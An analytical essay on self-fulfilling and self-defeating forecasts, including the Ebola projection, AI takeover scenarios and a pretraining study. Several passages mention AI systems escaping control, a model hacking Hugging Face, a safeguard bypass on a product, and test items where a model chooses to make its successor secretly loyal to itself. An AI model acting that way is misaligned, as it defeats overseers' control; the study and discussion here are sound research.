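Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it, because they have to know the whole curve, including how many people will believe the announcement. If the panel's audience trusts it only half as much as the panel assumes, b is −0.2 instead of −0.4 and the right announcement is 0.42, not 0.36. Palacio-Vera thinks this may keep forecasters from ever learning the correct figure. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not even exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

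Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is getting the private forecast right. That seems too optimistic for AI, because people disagree widely about a, the risk if nobody reacts, and hardly anyone has tried to estimate b.

A forecaster who doesn't know the curve can find the self-consistent forecast by trial and error. The usual practice is to publish a forecast, see what happens, fit a new forecast to the results and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this for machine learning, where predictions often feed into decisions that alter later data. In the paper's terms, a prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict, and *performatively stable* if it fits the outcomes that follow when people act on it, not just past outcomes. In the self-defeating example above, the first five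 forecasts are 0.5, 0.3, 0.38, 0.348 and 0.361. They approach the self-consistent forecast because each round's error is 40% of the previous one.

A bank that scores thousands of loan applicants every month can adjust its forecasts to fit the results. An AI takeover could happen at most once, so people forecasting it have no such results to use. They can see how governments respond to each published forecast, but not how the response changes the risk.

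A panel may do harm by publishing even the self-consistent forecast. In the self-fulfilling example, accurately announcing a risk of 0.5 leaves the risk at 0.5, while falsely announcing zero would leave it at 0.3. Where alarm makes governments careful, a panel has an incentive to exaggerate, because announcing certain disaster would cut the risk from 0.36 to 0.1. But a panel that exaggerated would probably lose its audience's trust, and its next warning would then have little effect.

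### When no announcement is accurate

Governments often act only once a risk passes some threshold. Suppose they act only if the panel announces a risk of at least 0.3, and that acting cuts the risk from 0.5 to 0.1. The risk is then 0.5 if the panel announces 0.29 and 0.1 if it announces 0.3, so every possible announcement is wrong by at least 0.2. The theorem doesn't apply here because the curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it. Such thresholds are common. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cutoff.

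Perdomo shows that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing announcements at random. In this example, the panel could announce 0.29 about 49% of the time and 0.3 otherwise. The average announcement and the average risk would then both be about 0.295. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can find such a forecast efficiently, no matter how abruptly people respond. This could be useful for a school with hundreds of pupils, but a panel warning of one disaster would still be wrong by about 0.2 whichever number it announced.

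Being right on average can also be a poor guide to a forecast's quality. In Perdomo's example, any announcement up to 0.5 makes the true probability 0.01 higher than announced, and any announcement above 0.5 makes it 0.01 lower. Switching at random between 0.5 and a figure just above it is right on average, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Announcing zero gives the event a 1% chance and an expected squared error of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good forecast has to steer events as well as match them. But announcing certainty gives the event a 99% chance and the same expected squared error as announcing zero, even though everyone would prefer the 1% chance if the event were a disaster.

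The threshold problem eases if governments act at different thresholds. Suppose these are spread between 0.2 and 0.4, so that the risk falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.1 as the announced figure rises through that range. Announcing 0.3 would then be accurate, but a panel could easily miss it by trial and error. If the panel started at 0.29 and always announced the latest result, its next announcements would be 0.32, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.14, and they would then alternate between 0.5 and 0.1 forever. If it moved only a third of the way towards each result, it would reach 0.3 in one step. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of later work on performative prediction, describes a method that slows retraining in this way to prevent large jumps.

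When there is a single sharp threshold, the panel does better to publish two conditional forecasts, a 50% risk if governments do nothing and a 10% risk if they act. Both can be accurate whatever governments decide, although the forecast whose condition isn't met is hard to score.

### When two forecasts are both accurate

Now suppose an alarming forecast starts a race. If the panel announces a risk of at least 0.5, each government concludes that the technology must be powerful and hurries to get it before its rivals, which raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.8. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 are then both self-consistent, because each matches the risk that results from announcing it. Their expected squared errors are equal, at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so a panel that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

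*Performative Prediction* led to similar findings in machine learning. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a self-fulfilling example in which the usual methods for finding a stable forecast settle on the one with the greatest error. The race example is harder because a better measure of error wouldn't help. The panel has to decide which outcome to bring about, which requires a value judgement as well as a forecast. Here the judgement is easy, and the panel can announce 0.2 without lying.

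In practice, a forecaster is only one of many influences on what governments believe. If governments already believe the risk is 0.8 and are racing, a newsletter forecast of 0.2 will be wrong. Merton thought people could break such a circle only by abandoning the belief that started it, and he doubted that information campaigns alone would persuade them to.

Palacio-Vera's model helps explain when a forecaster has this much influence. It contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, because each withdraws money if the others are likely to. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, because they stay off roads they expect others to use. Among hermits, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is working out a correct private one. Among trackers, the main obstacle is credibility, because a forecaster whom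 everyone believes can make a forecast come true that would otherwise have failed.

### Takeover warnings and forecasts of normality

Both camps' forecasts could work in either direction.

| Forecast | Readers' response | Effect on the predicted outcome | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI takeover is likely | Caution | Less likely | Self-defeating |
| An AI takeover is likely | A race | More likely | Self-fulfilling |
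| AI will stay normal | Steady work on institutions | More likely | Self-fulfilling |
| AI will stay normal | Complacency | Less likely | Self-defeating |

*AI 2027* warns that AI will soon be extremely powerful and that its makers may lose control of it. An official who believes both claims has a reason to slow AI development, but one who believes only the first has a reason to speed it up. The forecast's effect therefore depends partly on which of its claims readers believe.

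It also depends on what they expect other people to do. Two governments are trackers if each would hold back as long as the other did, and a vivid story about a race may persuade each that the other won't. Merton described the same process in wars that both sides think inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the stockpiles grow until the expectation of war helps to cause it. Ngo's objection to the AI Futures Project's focus on China is a worry of this kind. But some readers may behave more like hermits, who contribute to a common good when they think it is in danger and leave it to others when they don't. A warning that nobody has the problem under control gives them a reason to act.

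A forecast that AI will be a normal technology can encourage long-term work because people expect to have time to finish it. Someone who expects AI's effects to unfold over decades may think a fifteen-year reform of the civil service is worth starting, while someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 has little reason to begin. The same forecast could also lead a health minister to postpone spending on computer security from one budget to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations are meant to prevent this, but a busy reader may remember only the word "normal". If enough ministers put off the work, the institutions that were supposed to keep AI normal won't be ready.

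One publication can have both effects at once. Suppose a takeover warning makes some readers more careful, which contributes −0.4 to b, and leads others to race, which contributes +0.3. Then b is −0.1, and if a is 0.5, the self-consistent forecast is about 0.45. Anyone who looked only at the overall risk would conclude that the warning had hardly mattered, even though two groups of readers had reacted strongly to it.

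Both camps hope for a calm 2035, but it would make Kokotajlo's team look wrong and Narayanan and Kapoor look right, even if both publications had done equal good.

Determining which of these effects AI forecasts have had requires evidence, and such evidence is hard to interpret even for an epidemic with weekly case counts.

### The 2014 Ebola projection

By the summer of 2014, Ebola was spreading quickly through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 8 August. In late September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections for Liberia and Sierra Leone from a model called EbolaResponse. The CDC estimated that the two countries would have about 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody took further action and people didn't change their behaviour.

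That figure included a large allowance for unreported cases. Without it, the figure was about 550,000. Some allowance was reasonable because, according to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*, the WHO thought in August that the true number of cases was two to four times the reported number.

The epidemic turned out far smaller. *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* reports 3,897 confirmed cases in Liberia and 9,896 in Sierra Leone by July 2015, fewer than 14,000 in all. Many cases were never confirmed, but four times the confirmed total would still be only about 55,000.

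In *Ebola in West Africa*, its account of its own role, the CDC describes its model as key to making the American and global response faster and larger. The model implied that each month of delay would roughly triple the number of cases at the peak, which gave governments a reason to hurry. The African Union, with the CDC's help, sent nearly 1,000 doctors, nurses and other staff. On this account, the forecast was self-defeating, because it prompted a response that helped prevent the cases it projected.

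The forecast didn't fail, because it applied only if nobody did more, and people did more. But the low count doesn't show that the warning worked. The warning worked only if it changed what governments and residents did, those changes slowed the virus, and the epidemic would otherwise have grown much as the model projected. The final count could have been low even if any of these were false.

The timing makes it doubtful that the CDC's projection started the fall in Liberia's cases. Weekly confirmed cases there peaked at 364 in the first week of September, more than two weeks before the CDC published the projection, although the count also depends on how many samples laboratories can test. In Sierra Leone, weekly confirmed cases peaked in the last week of November, late enough for the warning to have mattered.

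*Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* dates the change in Liberia later, to after the warning. It estimates that until mid-October each patient in both countries infected more than 2.3 others on average, and that the number in Liberia then fell well below one, the level below which an epidemic shrinks. This timing is hard to reconcile with weekly confirmed cases, which never returned to their early September level.

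The projection may also have been too high from the start. Exponential growth requires a steady supply of new people to infect, but Ebola spreads mostly through close contact, so an outbreak can run out of relatives and neighbours. *A Three-Scale Network Model for the Early Growth Dynamics* simulated this and found that a single outbreak of the Liberian type grows exponentially at first and then linearly. With three separate outbreaks, the simulated growth stayed exponential, so whether the projection was too high depends on how often travellers carried the virus to new places. Experts already disagreed about this in November 2014, when *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, by Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, reported that different models gave different answers for Liberia.

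In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015), CDC researchers Washington and Meltzer later tried to measure how much the response achieved. The EbolaResponse model had projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October without further action, and there were 6,525. They estimate that admitting patients to treatment units alone prevented 2,244 cases, about 14% of the difference. They also studied community care centres and similar settings, where patients were less likely to infect others. But they calculated the prevented cases with the same model, so if it overestimated how fast the virus would have spread, it also overestimated how many cases the treatment units prevented. Even if the treatment units worked, the warning may not have been the reason they were built.

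A small calculation shows how little the final count can settle. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the warning prevented a catastrophe and that the projection was simply too high. A low count would be very likely either way, say 90% if the warning worked and 95% if the projection was too high. After seeing the low count, this person should put the chance that the warning worked at

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49,

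almost exactly where it was before.

More useful evidence would come from the steps between the projection and the outcome. Meeting minutes could show what officials had planned before they saw the projection and what they changed afterwards. Researchers could also compare districts where help arrived early with similar districts where it arrived late, as Merton compared industries whose unions did and didn't admit Black workers. The evidence so far suggests that the warning sped up a response that had already begun, and that it probably mattered more in Sierra Leone than in Liberia. It doesn't support crediting the projection with the whole difference between the projected 1.4 million cases and the actual number.

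## Evidence that AI forecasts have changed events

To show that an AI forecast changed events, someone would need evidence that it reached people who could act on it, that it led them to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done, and that their actions made the predicted outcome more or less likely. Most of the evidence so far covers only the first of these. The effect of the CDC's Ebola projection is still hard to determine, even though it gave a number and a deadline and could be checked against weekly case counts. AI forecasts are harder to assess because they offer less to check.

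### Governments

*AI 2027* reached the top of the American government. 80,000 Hours estimates that millions of people have read it and names Vice President JD Vance as one of them. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat helped to spread the scenario by interviewing Kokotajlo about it in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later, the Times released Douthat's conversation with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said that he had read Kokotajlo's paper and was worried. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

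In *AI 2027*, the people who want to keep using Agent-4 make much the same argument. Vance may have got it from the scenario, but he could easily have held it already. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which is dangerous in the wrong hands but can serve liberty in the right ones. He took a similar position in September 2026, when he told Americans not to be scared and called AI companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", as Sunil (2026) reports in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. Two weeks later, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he dismissed the fear of a "Skynet" that seizes nuclear weapons, but warned that the most powerful models already pose serious cybersecurity risks.

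Vance has other misgivings about AI, including unease about people treating AI systems as persons, which Axios describes in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). But his view on whether to slow development seems to have ended up about where it started. Without *AI 2027* he might have been more hostile to safety measures, or less worried about China, but nobody can check either possibility.

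President Trump's remarks are closer to the response that critics of race stories fear. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, 2026). About a week earlier, he had called recent concern about AI risks a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). He accepts that superintelligence would be enormously powerful but not that its makers might lose control of it. However, nothing suggests that he got these beliefs from a scenario. He had already made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy in January 2025, before either of the two texts existed.

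In Britain, by contrast, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called in November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He also warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. That is the central step in *AI 2027*, but many other people were giving the same warning by then. Sunil quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that September that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The resemblance between Burnham's warning and the scenario is therefore weak evidence that the scenario prompted the warning.

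### Scenarios or security incidents

The AI security incidents of 2026, rather than forecasts, could explain what governments did that year, and for some decisions they are clearly the better explanation. According to Fortune (2026), the American government took two unprecedented actions against Anthropic in the first half of the year. In April the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to accept certain contract language. In June the government put export controls on two of its models, Mythos and Fable, after someone discovered a way round Fable's safeguards that could have given users Mythos's full hacking abilities. Between these actions, Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that the president had dropped a broader measure. So in that half-year a flaw in one product led to restrictions,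 while more than a year of public argument about takeover had not produced the general order.

The safety debate of September 2026 is harder to explain. Sinha names two triggers, the OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face in July and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) also treats Coxon's warning as a cause of the alarm.

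Coxon's warning was also a forecast, so forecasts and incidents aren't entirely separate causes. His prediction was less detailed than the one in *AI 2027*, but he had worked at two leading AI companies and gave up a job over it, which probably made people take it more seriously. The debate that followed is some of the best evidence that a published AI forecast can influence public discussion, though it is little evidence of what detailed scenarios can do. Sinha notes that such a debate has occurred about once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training large models. That letter was a warning, so an incident isn't always necessary to start a debate.

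Timing can't show whether the scenario had an effect either, because the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in the same month as the hack. If politicians became more worried in September, the cause could be the scenario, the hack or both.

*AI 2027* may also have affected how people interpreted the hack. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo regards the hack as a real loss of control that combined several behaviours people had previously seen only separately. An official who had read *AI 2027* might see it as an early stage of that scenario, while a colleague who hadn't might see a software fault that engineers would fix. Sinha complains that reports of the incident used phrases such as "rogue agency", which he thinks misdirect public concern and derail policy.

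If scenarios and incidents reinforce each other, nobody can divide the credit for a policy change between them. In an invented example, the chance that a government tightens its rules is 5% with neither, 10% with a scenario alone, 20% with an incident alone and 40% with both. Together, the scenario and the incident raise the chance by 35 percentage points. Removing the scenario would lower it by 20 points and removing the incident would lower it by 30, which add up to more than the whole increase. Someone who attributes the new rules to the incident and someone who attributes them to the scenario could therefore both be right.

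Government briefing papers from before and after July 2026 would be better evidence. They could show whether officials used a scenario to interpret the hack or only mentioned it in speeches written later. For now, there is stronger evidence that the incidents caused specific government actions than that the scenarios did, though the scenarios may have affected how some officials understood the incidents.

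### Companies that hear they are in a race

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it can persuade companies and governments to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation and open discussion harder. They did not measure the effects of such talk. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh questioned whether the United States and China were really in a race to superintelligence and warned that believing in one could help to create it.

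*Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, suggests one way this could happen. In the model, several teams can each gain speed by spending less on safety, and the danger can grow when they know more about one another's progress. A team that knows it is just behind has more reason to take risks than one that doesn't know its position. *AI 2027* puts China's leading project two months behind America's, the sort of information that would make the teams in this model less careful. But real companies already watch each other closely and are unlikely to learn their position from a story.

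The most direct evidence is older than both texts and comes from people who decided to found OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

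If that is right, warnings about superintelligence helped to create two of the companies now trying to build it, and made the forecast that someone would build it more likely to come true. Altman's testimony may be unreliable, since he may have enjoyed teasing a critic, and founders tend to remember their motives as better than they were. Deep learning was also improving fast enough by 2015 to attract investment without the warnings. Still, his email dates from before the decision and gives a reason for it. No one has produced evidence this strong that *AI 2027* changed events.

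### A scenario and a bad day on the stock market

On a Sunday in February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published another AI scenario, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Its audience was investors, whose reactions show up in market prices within hours. The scenario is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers. Companies spend the money they save on more AI, which replaces more workers, who stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%. The scenario is a forecast about jobs and credit rather than takeover, since its AI never turns against anyone.

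Kawa notes in *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario* that Citrini and Shah told readers their piece was "a scenario, not a prediction". By 11 the next morning, their post announcing it had 4.5 million views. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1% that day and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%, or 821 points.

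Journalists and economists disagreed about how much of the fall the scenario caused. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thought the scenario may have played a role even though it contained no news. He compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some Americans who were already anxious about the economy and the approach of war. Choe's report for the Associated Press doesn't mention Citrini, and attributes the fall mainly to Trump's decision that weekend to raise a new global tariff from 10% to 15%, and to investors' existing fear of AI competition.

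Individual share prices are more informative than the index. According to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026), IBM fell 13.1% after Anthropic launched new coding tools, and American Express fell 7.2% after a research warning of mass unemployment from AI. The scenario had singled out American Express, Mastercard and Visa because AI agents that shop for people would look for ways to avoid card fees. Coding tools don't directly threaten a credit card company, and an economy-wide tariff can't easily explain a fall seven times as large as the market's. So the fall in American Express is fairly good evidence that the scenario moved at least some prices.

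The rest is uncertain, as the case of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, shows. Kawa lists it among the software companies whose shares were falling as the scenario spread. Choe attributes its 9.8% fall to another new Anthropic product, which searches software for security flaws. Both probably contributed, but we can't tell how much each did from one day's closing price. A proper study would compare the share prices of the companies Citrini named with those of similar companies it didn't name, hour by hour from publication.

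Software shares were also falling long before that Monday. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) reported that an index of American software shares was down 24% for the year. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), which central banks own, found that software shares around the world had done poorly all winter because investors feared that AI would take the companies' revenue. The scenario can account for at most a drop of a few percentage points on one day.

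This could have made the scenario more or less likely to come true, depending on how investors responded. In the scenario, software companies owned by private equity firms default on billions of dollars of loans. The BIS reported that investors were already withdrawing more money from private credit funds, especially those that had lent heavily to software companies. If a frightening story speeds up the withdrawals, sound companies may be unable to renew their loans, and the story would then be self-fulfilling, like a bank run. But lenders who became more careful in February 2026 would have less to lose in 2028, and Citrini and Shah said they hoped to leave readers better prepared. There is no good evidence yet of which effect was larger.

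The scenario also drew a reply within days from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, whose argument resembled the normal technology view. The firm's analyst Frank Flight argued that new technologies spread slowly at first, then faster, and then level off (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and daily use of generative AI at work was stable. Flight added that replacing office workers quickly would require far more computing power, and that its price would rise until at some point people were cheaper than machines. Investors therefore had both kinds of forecast by Thursday, which makes it even harder to identify either one's effect on later prices.

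### Members of the public

Survey experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers randomly assign what participants read. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three, with 10,800 participants in total, and published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a possible catastrophe. Others read headlines about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, or about its benefits.

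The study tested a common complaint, that stories about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Reading catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. Every group was much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is strong evidence that warnings about existential risk can raise concern, at least while people are completing a questionnaire. It also counts against the idea that such warnings distract from the problems Narayanan and Kapoor care most about.

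The experiments are less useful for judging whether a forecast changes events. *AI 2027* could affect a reader more than a headline does, because it takes an hour or more to read and follows characters through a plot. But very few people finish it, and most of those who do chose to read it. Concern must also lead to support for some policy before it can affect the outcome, and equally frightened voters may want opposite policies. An experiment could test whether the scenario changes policy views by giving participants the first half of *AI 2027* and asking some weeks later whether the United States should slow down or speed up AI development.

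### AI models

Unlike an epidemic or a recession, an AI system can be trained on forecasts about systems like itself. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, including research papers, news reports and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from this text how AI systems usually behave might behave that way itself.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a language model from scratch. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The researchers left the training text unchanged for one version and removed most discussion of AI for another. For the other two, they added millions of invented articles, stories and papers, about 1%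 of the total, in which AI systems behave badly for one version and well for the other.

They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. In one question, drawn from a passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor, the model has to choose whether to make its own successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to itself. The added documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The researchers left the other third out of the documents to see whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

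| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the added documents | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents about bad behaviour had a small effect on the situations they covered and none on new ones, which only weakly supports the worry that takeover stories make models behave worse. The comparison between the first two rows is stronger evidence, since ordinary writing about AI raised the share of bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But the researchers' filter removed nearly everything about AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent beings, so the comparison can't show that forecasts of takeover caused the increase. *AI 2027* didn't cause it, because the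 main collection of web text dates from 2024, before the forecast was published.

A single forecast is also far smaller than the body of text used in the experiment. The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about bad behaviour, equivalent to 110,000 reports of 50,000 tokens each. *AI 2027*, even with all the articles, videos and arguments it inspired, would be a small part of a modern training dataset.

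After this first stage, companies train models further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests before releasing them. When Tice and colleagues did the same, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to correct. But when they added the documents only near the end of the first stage, the harm lasted, so the order of training seems to matter. The benefit of the good examples lasted too. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

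Tice and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the experiment. Their models answered one question at a time and never had to carry out the action they chose. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use heavily. The effect might be stronger or weaker in a model hundreds of times larger.

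The results are encouraging for a company that worries about takeover stories, because adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI and lowered the models' average score on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. They therefore give little reason to stop publishing warnings. Tice and colleagues also name several essays that led them to the subject, including one by AI researcher Alex Turner on self-fulfilling misalignment. Turner's warning helped produce a possible remedy for the problem it described, so it is a modest example of a self-defeating forecast. It is also one of the few cases in which the people who acted have said in print what prompted them.

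### Readers who expect AI to be normal

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe many conversations with people responsible for AI strategy in various industries. These people had been planning for gradual change, but the hype about AI had made them doubt their approach. They say their essay *AI as Normal Technology* gave these people a framework that supported their intuitions and what they had seen at work.

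This would be a self-fulfilling effect if some of the strategists would otherwise have rushed. Companies that adopt AI gradually because they have read that adoption will be gradual make that forecast a little more accurate. The evidence is second-hand and comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who have the most reason to notice such an effect. They don't say how many strategists told them this, and someone who disliked the essay would have been less likely to seek them out. By their account, the essay also confirmed existing plans. Most of these companies would probably have moved slowly anyway, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give for slow diffusion.

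The essay also had a large audience outside business. In a single month of 2025, the New York Times ran three opinion pieces that discussed it in depth, one of them co-written by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Narayanan and Kapoor link part of that interest to disappointment with GPT-5. Events can therefore affect which forecasts people read. The Hugging Face hack may also have drawn readers to *AI 2027*. If so, a rise in its readership followed by new safety rules would be weak evidence that the scenario influenced the rules, because the hack could have caused both.

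There is no good evidence for the more serious charge against the normal technology view, that it delays safeguards by making people complacent. The American government allowed the sale of advanced chips to China in December 2025 and dropped its planned order on AI in May 2026, but Trump's stated reasons have little to do with expecting AI to be normal. In a post that Sunil quotes, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and at the United Nations he told other governments that superintelligence would decide who wins. He has resisted safeguards while expecting more from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The Brookings article that defended the chip sales did argue that superintelligence wasn't close, but it appeared after the decision.

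Complacency could still be delaying safeguards in places that get less attention, such as hospitals, but it would be hard to detect there. Someone usually records why an official ordered a new safeguard, but officials seldom have to explain leaving one out of the budget.

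## How to score forecasts that depend on what people decide

The AI Futures Project has published many forecasts with dates, which make them easier to check. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

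The prediction for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post says it is "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or slow it substantially. If companies or governments take that advice, the condition fails and nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

### Two forecasters and a slowdown

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

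Take two invented forecasters. A thinks fast AI has an 80% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 50%. A's overall probability of fast AI is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

B gives fast AI 20% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown only 10% likely. B's overall probability is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19.

If a slowdown comes and fast AI doesn't, A scores 0.45², or about 0.20, on the overall forecast and B scores 0.19², or about 0.04, so B looks much better. But A and B agreed about what would happen after a slowdown. Their main disagreement was about a world without one, so this outcome doesn't test it. B was also badly wrong about the slowdown itself, scoring 0.81 to A's 0.25. A had given the combination that occurred a 45% chance, compared with B's 9%.

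| What happens | Overall forecast: A | Overall forecast: B | "Fast AI if no slowdown": A | "Fast AI if no slowdown": B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, no fast AI | 0.20 | 0.04 | No score | No score |
| Slowdown, fast AI | 0.30 | 0.66 | No score | No score |
| No slowdown, fast AI | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| No slowdown, no fast AI | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Prediction markets refund all bets on a conditional question if the condition fails, and the last two columns follow the same rule. The rule is fair to A, but it works less well when forecasters can influence the condition. Someone who overstates the chance of fast AI and also campaigns for a slowdown will never be scored on the overstatement if the campaign succeeds.

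A second problem arises even when the condition holds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. They might win because the economy is already bad, so an accurate "yes" wouldn't mean that electing them does any damage. Slowdowns could work similarly, since governments are more likely to step in when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress would be equally likely if everyone left AI alone, and that governments impose a slowdown in 80% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones. Among the cases with no slowdown, the share with fast AI is

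0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

A forecaster who said 50%, meaning "if governments decided to leave AI alone", would be right, but would look too alarmed to anyone who checked only the cases in which governments did leave it alone. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying this difference with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. For AI policy, we can observe only one history, so forecasters should at least say which of the two questions they are answering.

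### What to write down in advance

A and B can avoid most of the trouble in the example by recording beforehand the condition, the probability they give it, and what would count as meeting it. Without the probability, a forecaster can use the condition as an excuse whenever the overall forecast looks bad. If the condition isn't defined, people will argue afterwards about whether it held. For example, they could disagree about whether there was a substantial deliberate slowdown if two leading companies delayed their next models by four months for safety tests while a third carried on. A usable definition might be "a law or agreement that stops at least two of the three leading companies from training larger models for six months or more", though the exact threshold matters less than setting one before the event.

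In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it hadn't been clear about whether its dates allowed for slowdowns. The supplementary material implied that they did, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that they didn't. The group decided to make all later dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. That is clearer, but taken literally the condition will never be met, because a company that spends even a week on extra safety tests is going slower than it could. The word "substantial" in the November version helps, but it still needs a number.

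Forecasters can also predict the stages along the way, which can be scored even if a later decision slows AI development. Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher tried to define that prediction precisely enough to test, and gave it about a 6% chance. The researcher gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had said what should happen earlier if it was right. If governments halt training in June 2027, predictions about the months before June can still be scored.

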